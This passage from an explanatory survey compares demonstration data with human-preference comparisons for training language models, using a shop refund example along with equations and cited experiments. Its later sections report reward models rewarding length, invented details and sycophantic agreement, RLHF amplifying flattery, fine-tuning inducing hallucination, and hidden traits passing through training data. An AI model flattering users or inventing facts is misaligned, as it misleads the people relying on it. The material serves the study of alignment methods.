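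The simple rule may also be wrong. If all the comparisons resemble A against B, "sympathetic replies win" explains the choices just as well as "replies that offer an allowed remedy win". A model optimised for the first rule would sympathise with customers but might not offer them store credit.

To test their explanation, the researchers looked for tasks where checking should be no easier than writing. One was summarising a post in two words. Similarly, if the shop's model could only answer "refund", "credit" or "refuse", scoring the three options would be the same as knowing what to write. On the two-word summaries, the online method's advantage almost disappeared, with win rates of 23.2% against 21.9%. The other task scored summaries by how closely their words matched a hidden human summary. A good judge would need to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The online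 method gave no improvement on this task.

In one study, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Tests of five other explanations found evidence against each, though not enough to exclude them completely. The evidence comes from small models on one kind of task.

The generation–verification gap is a reason to train a judge, but it doesn't show what data the judge should learn from. Both methods in these experiments used human comparisons, and the researchers note that similar arguments could apply to imitation learning. Sun and van der Schaar's discriminator, for example, is a judge trained on demonstrations.

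### Teaching when as well as how

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training models on a small budget, gives a recent version of the argument. Verma's team fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples of experts using a search engine, in which many of the experts searched again when the first results were poor. The model learned to write neat queries and confident answers, but when its first search on a real question returned mediocre results, it answered without searching again.

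Verma concludes that imitation can teach anything a person can demonstrate but "cannot reach anything you can only judge". No set of examples covers every case where a second search is worthwhile, and a perfect imitator is no better than the demonstrator. Training on a reward lets the model try its own approach and get feedback on whether its answer was right.

The first of these reasons applies to comparisons as well, since no set of comparisons covers every situation either. But a reward can score the model's own decision to stop searching, which a demonstration can't do. The reward in Verma's experiments came from a program that checked answers against known facts, not from people choosing between replies. The experiments therefore support the claim that models learn something from having their answers judged that they don't learn from imitation, but they are weaker evidence about human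 preferences.

### The policy must produce something worth choosing

The main reply to all these arguments is that a judge can only choose among the answers the policy writes. If the policy offers store credit in one of every 1,000 replies, a judge will see such a reply in about one of every 500 pairs. If the policy never offers store credit, only a demonstration can introduce it.

Verma describes the same problem with rewards from a program. If a model can't make a reasonable attempt at a task, nearly all its attempts score zero, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. When he trained a model this way, its existing abilities mostly became more reliable. Its first-attempt accuracy rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

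Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, likewise describes preference training as adjusting choices among answers the model can already produce. The rejected answer has to be plausible, because comparing an excellent reply with random text teaches a competent model little. If the chosen reply is shorter, friendlier and more accurate than the rejected one, the pair doesn't show which difference mattered. Raschka points out that consistent demonstrations can teach style on their own, and he would add preference training only to fix a measured failure that pairs of answers capture well.

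Demonstrations aren't always necessary. Christiano and colleagues' robot started with random movements and learned to do backflips from human comparisons alone. This worked because one failed backflip can be slightly better than another, so a person could reward small steps towards the goal. Tone can improve in the same way, from curt to polite to kind. But if a model never mentions store credit when it answers refund questions, the person comparing its answers has no such steps to reward. InstructGPT and Llama 2's chat models both learned from demonstrations before they learned from preferences.

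## The case for using both

The standard pipeline uses demonstrations to train the starting policy and only comparisons to train the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, argue that this sequence under-uses the data and creates a mismatch between the reward model and the answers the policy eventually writes. They propose learning a single reward from both kinds of data. Their approach treats an expert's reply as a choice among all the replies she could have written, made by the same hidden standard that a judge uses to choose between two.

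### One model of choice

Zeng and colleagues work this out with statistical models of choice. Suppose an expert assigns a reward $r(x,y)$ to every possible answer but doesn't always pick the best one. In these models, the chance that she writes answer $y$ follows the same formula as the best policy under the RLHF objective, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is how often she would write each answer out of habit, and $\beta$ measures how loosely she follows the reward, so when $\beta$ is small she nearly always writes the best answer.

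Suppose the shop's agent could write only three replies to the customer with the headphones: the curt reply A, the sympathetic reply B, and reply C, which offers store credit. Their rewards $r$ are 1, 2 and 4, the agent's habits alone would make each reply equally likely, and $\beta = 1$. Then $e^r$ is about 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, which add up to 64.7, so the agent writes A about 4% of the time, B 11% and C 84%.

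Now someone with the same standard has to choose between two answers, $y^+$ and $y^-$. In this model the odds between two answers don't depend on what else is available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Taking away the other answers therefore leaves

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x) + \pi^*(y^- \mid x)}.$$

Substituting the first formula into this one, $Z(x)$ appears in every term and cancels. If the reference gives the two answers equal probability, it cancels too:

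$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)/\beta}}{e^{r(x,y^+)/\beta} + e^{r(x,y^-)/\beta}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the Bradley–Terry formula. A judge with the agent's standard would pick B over A 73% of the time, and when the agent writes one of the two, it also writes B 73% of the time.

No real language model meets the condition on the reference, because none gives all answers equal probability. If the reference made A ten times as common as B and did not cancel, the formula would predict that judges pick A 79% of the time, although B scores higher. A writer who falls back on stock phrases might choose this way, but a judge sees both replies and has no reason to favour the more common one. The joint method keeps the reference for demonstrations and leaves it out for comparisons, so the two kinds of data share a reward but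 not quite the same model of choice.

### Learning one reward from both

Li and colleagues call their method Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). In Zeng and colleagues' notation, it looks for the reward that makes both sets of data as probable as possible:

$$\max_r\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi^*_r(y^* \mid x)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

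Here $\pi^*_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$, and developers choose the weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. If $\gamma = 0$, only the comparisons affect the reward, and developers can finish the reward model before training the policy, as in ordinary RLHF. If $\alpha = 0$, the reward comes from demonstrations alone.

The demonstration term is harder to compute, because $\pi^*_r$ contains $Z(x)$, the sum that DPO avoids. Raising this term amounts to raising the score of the demonstrated answer relative to the answers that the best policy for the current reward would write. The algorithm estimates the second part by sampling, and repeats three steps:

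1. The current policy answers the prompts from the demonstrations.
2. The reward model learns to score each demonstration above the policy's answer, and each winner of a comparison above the loser.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the updated reward.

Suppose the agent's last 20 replies to such customers were 17 of type C, two of type B and one of type A. Separately, judges compared A with B 100 times and picked B 73 times. The demonstrations put C far ahead, but only three of them are of type A or B. The comparisons measure the gap between A and B well but don't include C. If every record counts equally, $\beta = 1$ and the reference is uniform, the joint estimate keeps C at 85%, its share of the demonstrations, and divides the other 15% into 10.9% for B and 4.1% for A.

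The standard pipeline handles the same records differently. SFT makes B twice as likely as A, and optimisation against the reward model then multiplies that ratio by 2.7, giving 5.4, so the pipeline counts people's preference for B twice. This is a mistake if the aim is to recover the expert's standard, though a developer who only wants fewer curt replies may not mind. C is a bigger problem, since its score depends entirely on how the reward model generalises from comparisons that never included it.

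Developers can also approximate the joint method without a reward model. If they apply the algebra behind DPO to the objective and drop the requirement that the policy be the best one for some reward, they get the SFT loss plus a weighted DPO loss. Zeng and colleagues identify this as an existing method, regularized preference optimization. Like DPO, it trains without sampling new answers from the policy.

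### What language models gained

Zeng and colleagues, several of whom also developed AIHF, report a test of AIHF's reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The score is the share of pairs where the reward model rates the better answer higher, so guessing would score about 50%.

Two reward models started from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. One learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 compared various models' answers to 64,000 prompts. The other learned from both UltraFeedback and UltraChat, a collection of model-written conversations that served as demonstrations.

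| Reward model learned from | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 95.11% | 56.58% | 63.69% | 69.22% | 71.15% |
| Comparisons and demonstrations | 94.41% | 55.37% | 63.98% | 76.75% | 72.63% |

The average rose by about 1.5 points, and all of the gain came from reasoning. Across the other three categories, the reward model trained on both kinds of data did slightly worse, averaging 71.3% compared with 71.8%. It is not clear why general conversations would help a reward model judge reasoning and little else.

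The starting model had already been through SFT on UltraChat, so the improvement in reasoning suggests that demonstrations can still improve a reward model after SFT has used them. But the better reward model also had more training data, and the table can't show whether the same number of extra preference comparisons would have helped as much. The researchers also generated the losing answers with the starting model and then trained on the combined pairs, so the result reflects pooling the data, not the repeated exchange between reward and policy.

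The researchers also trained complete policies and compared them with the results of DPO, SPIN and other methods, including regularized preference optimization, which also uses both kinds of data. They report that the AIHF policy was better aligned across a range of tasks. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published the method at ICLR under a new title, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*. In the RewardBench test, one model wrote the demonstrations and another judged the comparisons, so the results are better evidence about the mathematics of combining the data than about combining human writing with human judgement.

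### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Robotics offers clearer evidence that the two kinds of data complement each other. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, describe demonstrations as informative but inaccurate, because people find robot arms hard to steer. Preference comparisons are more accurate, but each provides little information. Their method, DemPref, therefore uses demonstrations to make a rough estimate of the reward and comparisons to refine it.

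DemPref assumes that the reward of a movement is a weighted sum of a few known features, so learning the reward means finding the weights. In a driving simulator, the features were the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other vehicles. DemPref starts by treating all weights as equally likely. After each demonstration, it raises the probability of weights under which that movement would have scored well, using the same exponential form as the choice model above. It then generates pairs of movements, asks the person to pick one from each, and updates its estimate after every answer.

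Palan and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments: driving, landing a spacecraft, and reaching for a goal with a robot arm. A program with known weights simulated the person, so the researchers could measure how close the learned weights were to the true ones. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, DemPref learned the weights as accurately as comparisons alone did with 30 in the driving task, 35 in the landing task and 20 in the reaching task. One demonstration thus saved 10 to 25 comparisons.

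More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one in the landing task and, early on, in the driving task. In the reaching task, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce in that task, and Palan and colleagues explain that several poor ones concentrate the initial estimate around the wrong values, which the comparisons then have to correct.

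They also found a way to limit the damage from a poor demonstration. In a variant of the method, the person ranks the demonstration against two new movements, and the top-ranked one takes the demonstration's place in the next round. When the researchers deliberately began with a poor demonstration, 10 rounds of this variant achieved what took the ordinary method about 20 rounds in the landing task and far more than 25 in the driving task. With a good demonstration, the ordinary method needed about 15 rounds for landing and 20 for driving.

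Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that collecting demonstrations before preference comparisons is at least as informative as the reverse order. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it is collected, because it doesn't answer a particular question, but the algorithm can use it to choose better questions. If the shop's agent has already shown that she offers store credit, for example, the developers can use their comparisons to learn about tone. The proof assumes the exponential choice model for demonstrations and an algorithm that always asks the question it expects to learn the most from.

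Bıyık and colleagues' work is also relevant to the complaint that comparisons are noisy. An earlier rule for choosing questions selected pairs where both answers seemed equally likely. They show that two identical movements satisfy this rule, although choosing between them provides no information. Their replacement rule favours questions whose answer the algorithm can't predict but the person can give easily.

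Some comparisons can supply far more information than others. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, as much as a fair coin toss. When two replies differ by only 0.1 in score, a comparison supplies at most about 0.002 bits, so it would take more than 500 of them to equal one clear choice. Bıyık and colleagues also add a rule that ends the questions once the expected information is no longer worth the effort of asking.

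DemPref also treats the two kinds of data as unequally reliable. In most of Bıyık and colleagues' experiments, the coefficient that multiplies the reward in the choice model is 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. A movement that scores one point higher than another is therefore 2% more likely to be the one a person demonstrates, but 2.7 times as likely to win a comparison. Anyone combining the data has to decide how much to trust each kind, and choosing the weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ in AIHF is a similar decision.

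Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each used DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and a method that learned a reward from five demonstrations alone. They rated the robot's performance higher with DemPref and said they would rather use that system again. With demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't head for the goal, because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which stood closer to the robot in one of the tests than in training. But participants didn't find DemPref easier to use, partly because it took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison. The study didn't test comparisons alone, so it supports adding comparisons to demonstrations but doesn't show whether adding demonstrations to comparisons helps.

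These results are harder to apply to language models than the shared mathematics suggests. The researchers chose the features in advance, so only a handful of weights were left to learn, and one good demonstration can rule out most of the possibilities. Nobody has a list of the features that make a good reply to a customer, so a language model's reward model has to learn which features matter as well as how much. The reduction of 10 to 25 comparisons also comes from simulated people who answered exactly as the choice model predicts. Real people may not apply the same standard when they give demonstrations as when they compare options. Palan and colleagues cite a study which found that people want self-driving cars to drive less aggressively than they do themselves.

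The standard pipeline for language models also starts with demonstrations, but unlike DemPref, it doesn't use them to learn the reward.

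## What each kind of data assumes, and what happens when the assumption fails

How far developers should trust each kind of data depends on what it assumes. Demonstrations involve assumptions about the expert and the model in training, while preference data involves assumptions about the judge. Sun and van der Schaar nevertheless count freedom from modelling assumptions among the advantages of demonstrations.

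### One score for each answer

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions in the usual interpretation of preference data: each annotator has a preference between the answers, the annotation task captures it, and pooling the choices recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. The Bradley–Terry model then represents that signal as a single score for each answer.

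*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people's preferences are steady. Ten participants who had compared pairs of answers judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use for testing models.

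The Bradley–Terry model can accommodate this because it treats choices as partly random. If someone picks one answer 80% of the time, two of their choices will match 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). An 80% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4. But the model also assumes that the scores stay fixed, and the figure could have been the same if some participants had changed their minds over the three days.

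Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who judged pairs from an existing dataset matched the original choice 59% of the time, and the dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement with their own annotators. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, three annotators agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time on average. One pair had a Cohen's kappa of −0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher in *TaP* (2025), where annotators could also call a tie and agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples.

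Using experts as raters doesn't necessarily produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 model-written replies to mental-health messages. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings have little in common, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and some were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

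In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different clinical priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. An average of their ratings would match none of these. They rated single replies instead of comparing pairs, but demonstrations would have the same problem. If the psychiatrists had written the replies themselves, SFT would have taught the model a mixture of their three approaches without identifying which was which.

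Other disagreements are about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that when annotators split, they often wanted different lengths or formats, or disagreed about whether and how a model should refuse a request. A single score turns such a split into a small advantage for the majority's preference, which optimisation can magnify. If two-thirds of annotators prefer a short reply to a long one, the Bradley–Terry model scores the short reply 0.69 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF multiplies the odds of the short reply relative to the long one by about 1,000, so users who prefer the long reply almost never see it.

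Pairwise choices can also hide how a population divides. Suppose half of the judges rank the three replies to the customer with the headphones A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if all six possible rankings are equally common, even though a third of the judges then like B best, compared with none in the first population. If each judge compares only one pair, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, when annotators have different preferences, identifying the mix requires rankings of three or more answers.

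Developers can give each annotator a separate reliability parameter, so that careful annotators count for more. This helps when some annotators apply a shared standard more carelessly than others, but not when they have different standards. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that developers must first decide whether to estimate an average reward, one for each group, or one for each user.

### Preferences that run in a circle

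Scores put answers in order. If C scores above B and B above A, then C scores above A. A group's preferences needn't follow this rule, even when every member's do. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the classic example, known as the Condorcet paradox, which needs only three people. It could arise at the shop like this:

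| Judge | What the judge wants | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A short reply | A, B, C |
| Customer | A kind reply | B, C, A |
| Consumer adviser | A definite outcome | C, A, B |

Reply A is curt, B is sympathetic and offers to ask a manager, and C offers store credit. The adviser ranks B last because it may raise false hopes. Each judge's ranking is consistent, but two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

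No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. To predict a two-thirds preference, the Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the scores would have to satisfy

$$r_A - r_B = 0.69, \qquad r_B - r_C = 0.69, \qquad r_C - r_A = 0.69.$$

The left-hand sides add up to zero and the right-hand sides to 2.08.

If developers fit the model anyway, the result depends on which pairs they collected. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, A, B and C receive the same score, and the reward model predicts 50% for every choice. If the developers compared only A with B and B with C, A scores 1.4 points above C, so the reward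 model predicts that people will choose the curt refusal over store credit 80% of the time, although two of the three judges would choose store credit.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model fits if and only if each answer can be given a positive number such that the odds in favour of one answer over another equal the ratio of their numbers. Odds must therefore multiply along a chain. If B beats A 73% of the time (odds of 2.7) and C beats B 88% of the time (odds of 7.4), then C must beat A 95% of the time (odds of 20). If judges choose C over A only 80% of the time, their preferences aren't circular, but the model still can't fit them.

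Liu, Long and colleagues set a weaker requirement, that the answer most people prefer gets the higher score, whatever the size of the gap. Even so, they prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if majority preferences contain no cycle, such as most people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. When they randomly drew the proportions of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. With at least three judges, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

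This last result is less damaging than it sounds. It assumes that judges draw their rankings independently from a distribution in which every answer's attractiveness is within a fixed factor of every other's, but replies to a real customer include some that nearly everybody dislikes. A circle among nearly equal replies would also do little harm, because any of them would be acceptable. The result matters most when people disagree about what a good answer is, as the psychiatrists did.

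Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that avoids scores. It trains a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then looks for a policy that no other policy can beat. For the three replies above, that policy would give each one a third of the time. Standard RLHF with a weak KL penalty would tend to settle on one of them.

Model judges can have circular preferences too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested them on long answers to questions and found circular preferences in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single model can behave like the three people at the shop, drawing each choice from one of several internally consistent orderings. If so, replacing a group of annotators with one model doesn't guarantee consistent scores.

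### The same scale for every prompt

Sun's complaint that reward models put hard and easy prompts on one scale has some measured support, though from search engines rather than chat. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare documents for the same search query and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The model also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answered the query. Because the questions were the same for every query, the researchers could use the answers to convert each query's scores to a common scale.

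For the middle 90% of queries on one benchmark, the conversion factor ranged from 0.86 to 2.72. A one-point gap in scores could therefore mean a difference in relevance about three times as large on one query as on another. Raw scores were also a poor guide to human grades across queries. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was 0.538 before conversion and 0.795 after.

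If chat data behave similarly, RLHF will optimize too strongly or too weakly on some prompts. For a given $\beta$, a one-point reward gap always multiplies the odds of the better reply by the same factor, whether the improvement is large or trivial. A developer could avoid this by using a separate $\beta$ for each prompt, but would need something like the five questions to choose it.

Asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts may also produce better comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models label quality as depending on the annotator's ability and the gap between the answers. It proposes this method because answers to different prompts differ more on average, so they are easier to rank correctly. These comparisons would also link scores across prompts, which ordinary comparisons do not.

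### Judges who reward the wrong thing

The remaining assumption about comparisons is that judges prefer an answer because it is better. They may instead favour it because it is long, agrees with them, or is persuasive despite being wrong.

The evidence on length goes back to Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists later studies that found reward models favouring length. The effect can be modest. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The answers it chose were 7.5% longer on average than those it rejected, and it picked the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. These figures support the researchers' conclusion that length wasn't the main influence on its choices.

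The bias doesn't always favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution was short | Accuracy when it was long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
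| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model seems to have relied almost entirely on length. Removing the length signal cut its accuracy on long correct solutions to 46.6%, about the level of guessing. The other four models favoured short solutions, and removing the signal raised their accuracy on long correct ones to between 69.8% and 81.4%. Developers therefore can't correct for length simply by penalising long answers.

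Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes reward models as relying on several misleading features at once, including a confident tone, agreement with the user and invented supporting details. If developers remove only the reward for length, optimisation can exploit the others instead. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that some of the preference for length may be genuine, because a thorough explanation takes more words than a vague one. Reward models trained on demonstrations can have a similar problem with length.

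Sycophancy is agreeing with users when they are wrong. If the customer with the headphones writes, "Your website promises refunds within 60 days," which is false, a sycophantic reply would accept the claim. To find out whether judges encourage such replies, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to measure how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user. On 299 examples, the model matched the majority verdict of three researchers 92% of the time.

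| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's 2022 dataset, for which crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment has annotators from five countries. People preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. When users made correct factual claims, the preference for agreement was 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. When they made unfounded claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly favoured replies that disagreed. Sycophancy in the data therefore depends on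 who judges and what the researchers ask them.

But optimisation can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much. Suppose the reference policy accepts the customer's false claim in a share $p$ of its replies. In the notation used for RLHF earlier, optimisation changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)},$$

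where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the replies that accept the claim and $m_0$ is the average over the replies that don't. Sycophancy increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

In HH-RLHF, judges chose the more agreeable answer in 59% of the pairs that differed in agreement, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35. Suppose the reward model scores replies that accept the customer's false claim higher by that amount than replies that don't, and the reference policy accepts the claim in 20% of its replies. Optimisation raises that share to 26% with $\beta = 1$ and to 90% with $\beta = 0.1$. These figures are only illustrative, because a real reward model would also score accuracy, which might outweigh the gap.

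If the reference policy almost never accepts false claims, $p$ is close to zero and there is little to amplify, so good demonstrations before RLHF offer some protection. Because $e^{r/\beta}$ grows quickly when $\beta$ is small, a few very high-scoring sycophantic replies can raise the share of such replies even if sycophantic replies score lower on average. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that sycophantic replies often got higher rewards, and that this changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting from the reward the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing.

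OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. According to Shapira and colleagues, the company said its training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals.

Models used in place of human judges can also reward inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that might lead a model judge to do this. They wrote grading criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the resulting scores. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasised criteria agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the increase depended on which values the judge used.

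### Experts who are not optimal

Imitation avoids these judging errors but relies on the expert. Sun describes behavioural cloning as assuming that every choice in the data was optimal. The choice model behind inverse reinforcement learning allows for mistakes, so a reward that explains the expert's behaviour can be right even if the expert sometimes writes a poor reply.

A reward learned from demonstrations can't correct for a consistent distortion in them. Suppose a shop requires its customer service agents to finish each conversation within three minutes, so they rarely explain how store credit works. The learned reward would score such explanations low, as if customers disliked them. If the same agents compared two replies without a time limit, they might prefer the one with the explanation.

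The choice model also assumes that the expert considered every possible answer, a limitation that Zeng and colleagues point out. Suppose 840 of the shop's 1,000 recorded replies offer store credit and none offer to exchange the headphones. With $\beta = 1$ and equal habits, even one exchange offer would put the score for exchanges 6.7 points below store credit, and having none implies a still lower score. But the agents may not have known that the shop allowed exchanges. A comparison avoids this problem because the judge sees both options.

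Demonstrations must cover the situations the model will meet. If every recorded customer wrote between 31 and 60 days after buying, the model can fit the demonstrations just as well by learning "refuse the refund and offer store credit" as by learning the shop's real rule. It may then offer credit on day 75, when the customer isn't entitled to any. Comparisons also depend on the prompts that developers choose, and could catch this mistake only if they include a prompt from such a customer and the judge knows the rule.

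### Facts the model doesn't know

An expert often knows things that the model hasn't learned, and SFT makes the expert's words more probable regardless. If she writes that a pair of headphones has a 38-hour battery and that fact wasn't in the model's earlier training data, SFT pushes the model to produce "38" when it has no basis for that number.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts it already knew and facts new to it, then tested it on other facts left out of training. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the left-out facts reached 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points as the model began to learn the new facts. It stayed stable when the researchers repeated the training with only the known facts, so the loss came from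 learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself.

The result agrees with a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, in which a model had to answer questions from memory. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), later studies have found the same effect in long answers and in ordinary instruction data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on facts about new people quickly lost accuracy on the people it had learned about in pre-training, and took longer to learn about the new ones.

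The share of new facts in the training data may matter less than how they are distributed across types of fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that a model was more prone to errors when all the facts of one type in its training data, such as people's birthplaces, were new. Training on new facts weakened the model's attention to the key names in a question, so it relied too heavily on the surrounding words. Adding a few known facts late in training largely reversed the effect. *How do language models learn facts?* found that mixing in known facts helped only partly, so the benefit may depend on the model or on when the known facts are added.

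Developers can instead limit the demonstrations to what the model already knows, or teach it the relevant facts through further pre-training before SFT. Limiting the demonstrations removes part of the reason for using experts, who can add what the model lacks. This matters less when the expert shows the model how to use information than when she supplies a fact to remember. In the refund example, the shop's rules are in the prompt, so the model can learn to offer store credit without memorising anything about the shop.

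Comparisons carry less of this risk, since the policy usually writes the answers being compared. But a judge who can't check a detail may reward a reply for including it, and *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that reward models favour invented details, among other features.

### Traits that don't show in the text

SFT changes the whole model to make the demonstrated tokens more probable, and the change can include traits a reader wouldn't notice in the text. Researchers showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write number sequences unrelated to owls. After training on these numbers, another copy of the original model also became fonder of owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different starting models.

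This risk is smaller for a lab that trains its model on another developer's outputs than for one that trains a new model on the outputs of a close relative, such as an earlier version. It doesn't apply to text that people write. But reading demonstrations carefully can't rule out harm. In October 2026, Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

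Preference data also carry hidden influences. DPO often trains on answers that other models wrote, as in the ready-made pairs for Apertus. *Reward Bias Substitution* also reports that reward models can inherit values from the pretrained models they are built on, and no annotator chose those values.

### What the data can determine about the reward

Even if every assumption holds, neither kind of data determines the reward completely. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. It doesn't affect policy optimisation, which only compares answers to the same prompt, but it matters if developers compare scores across prompts, for instance to select training data. Zeng and colleagues note that knowing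 the reward of one reference answer is enough to fix the constant, and an expert's demonstration could serve as that answer if its reward were known.

The comparisons must also connect the answers. If judges compare A with B and C with D but never compare across these pairs, the data can't show whether C is better than A. A reward model will still estimate the gap, but only by generalising from other comparisons. The size of the gaps is uncertain too, because a careful judge who sees small differences can choose in the same way as a careless judge who sees large ones.

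For demonstrations, the choice model gives the same reward formula as the derivation of DPO, with $\pi^*$ now meaning how often the expert writes each answer. This formula also leaves an unknown constant for each prompt. With unlimited data, demonstrations would therefore determine the same reward differences between answers as comparisons do, but only if developers already knew both $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

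The agent's replies alone don't reveal $\beta$ or her habits. Suppose she writes C 20 times as often as A. Then C is worth 3 points more than A if $\beta = 1$ and 6 points more if $\beta = 2$. If her habits alone would make her write C 20 times as often, the two are worth the same. Similarly, an agent may open every reply with "I'm sorry" because customers value it or because it is a reflex, and her replies can't show which. A judge could settle the question by comparing otherwise identical replies with and without the apology.

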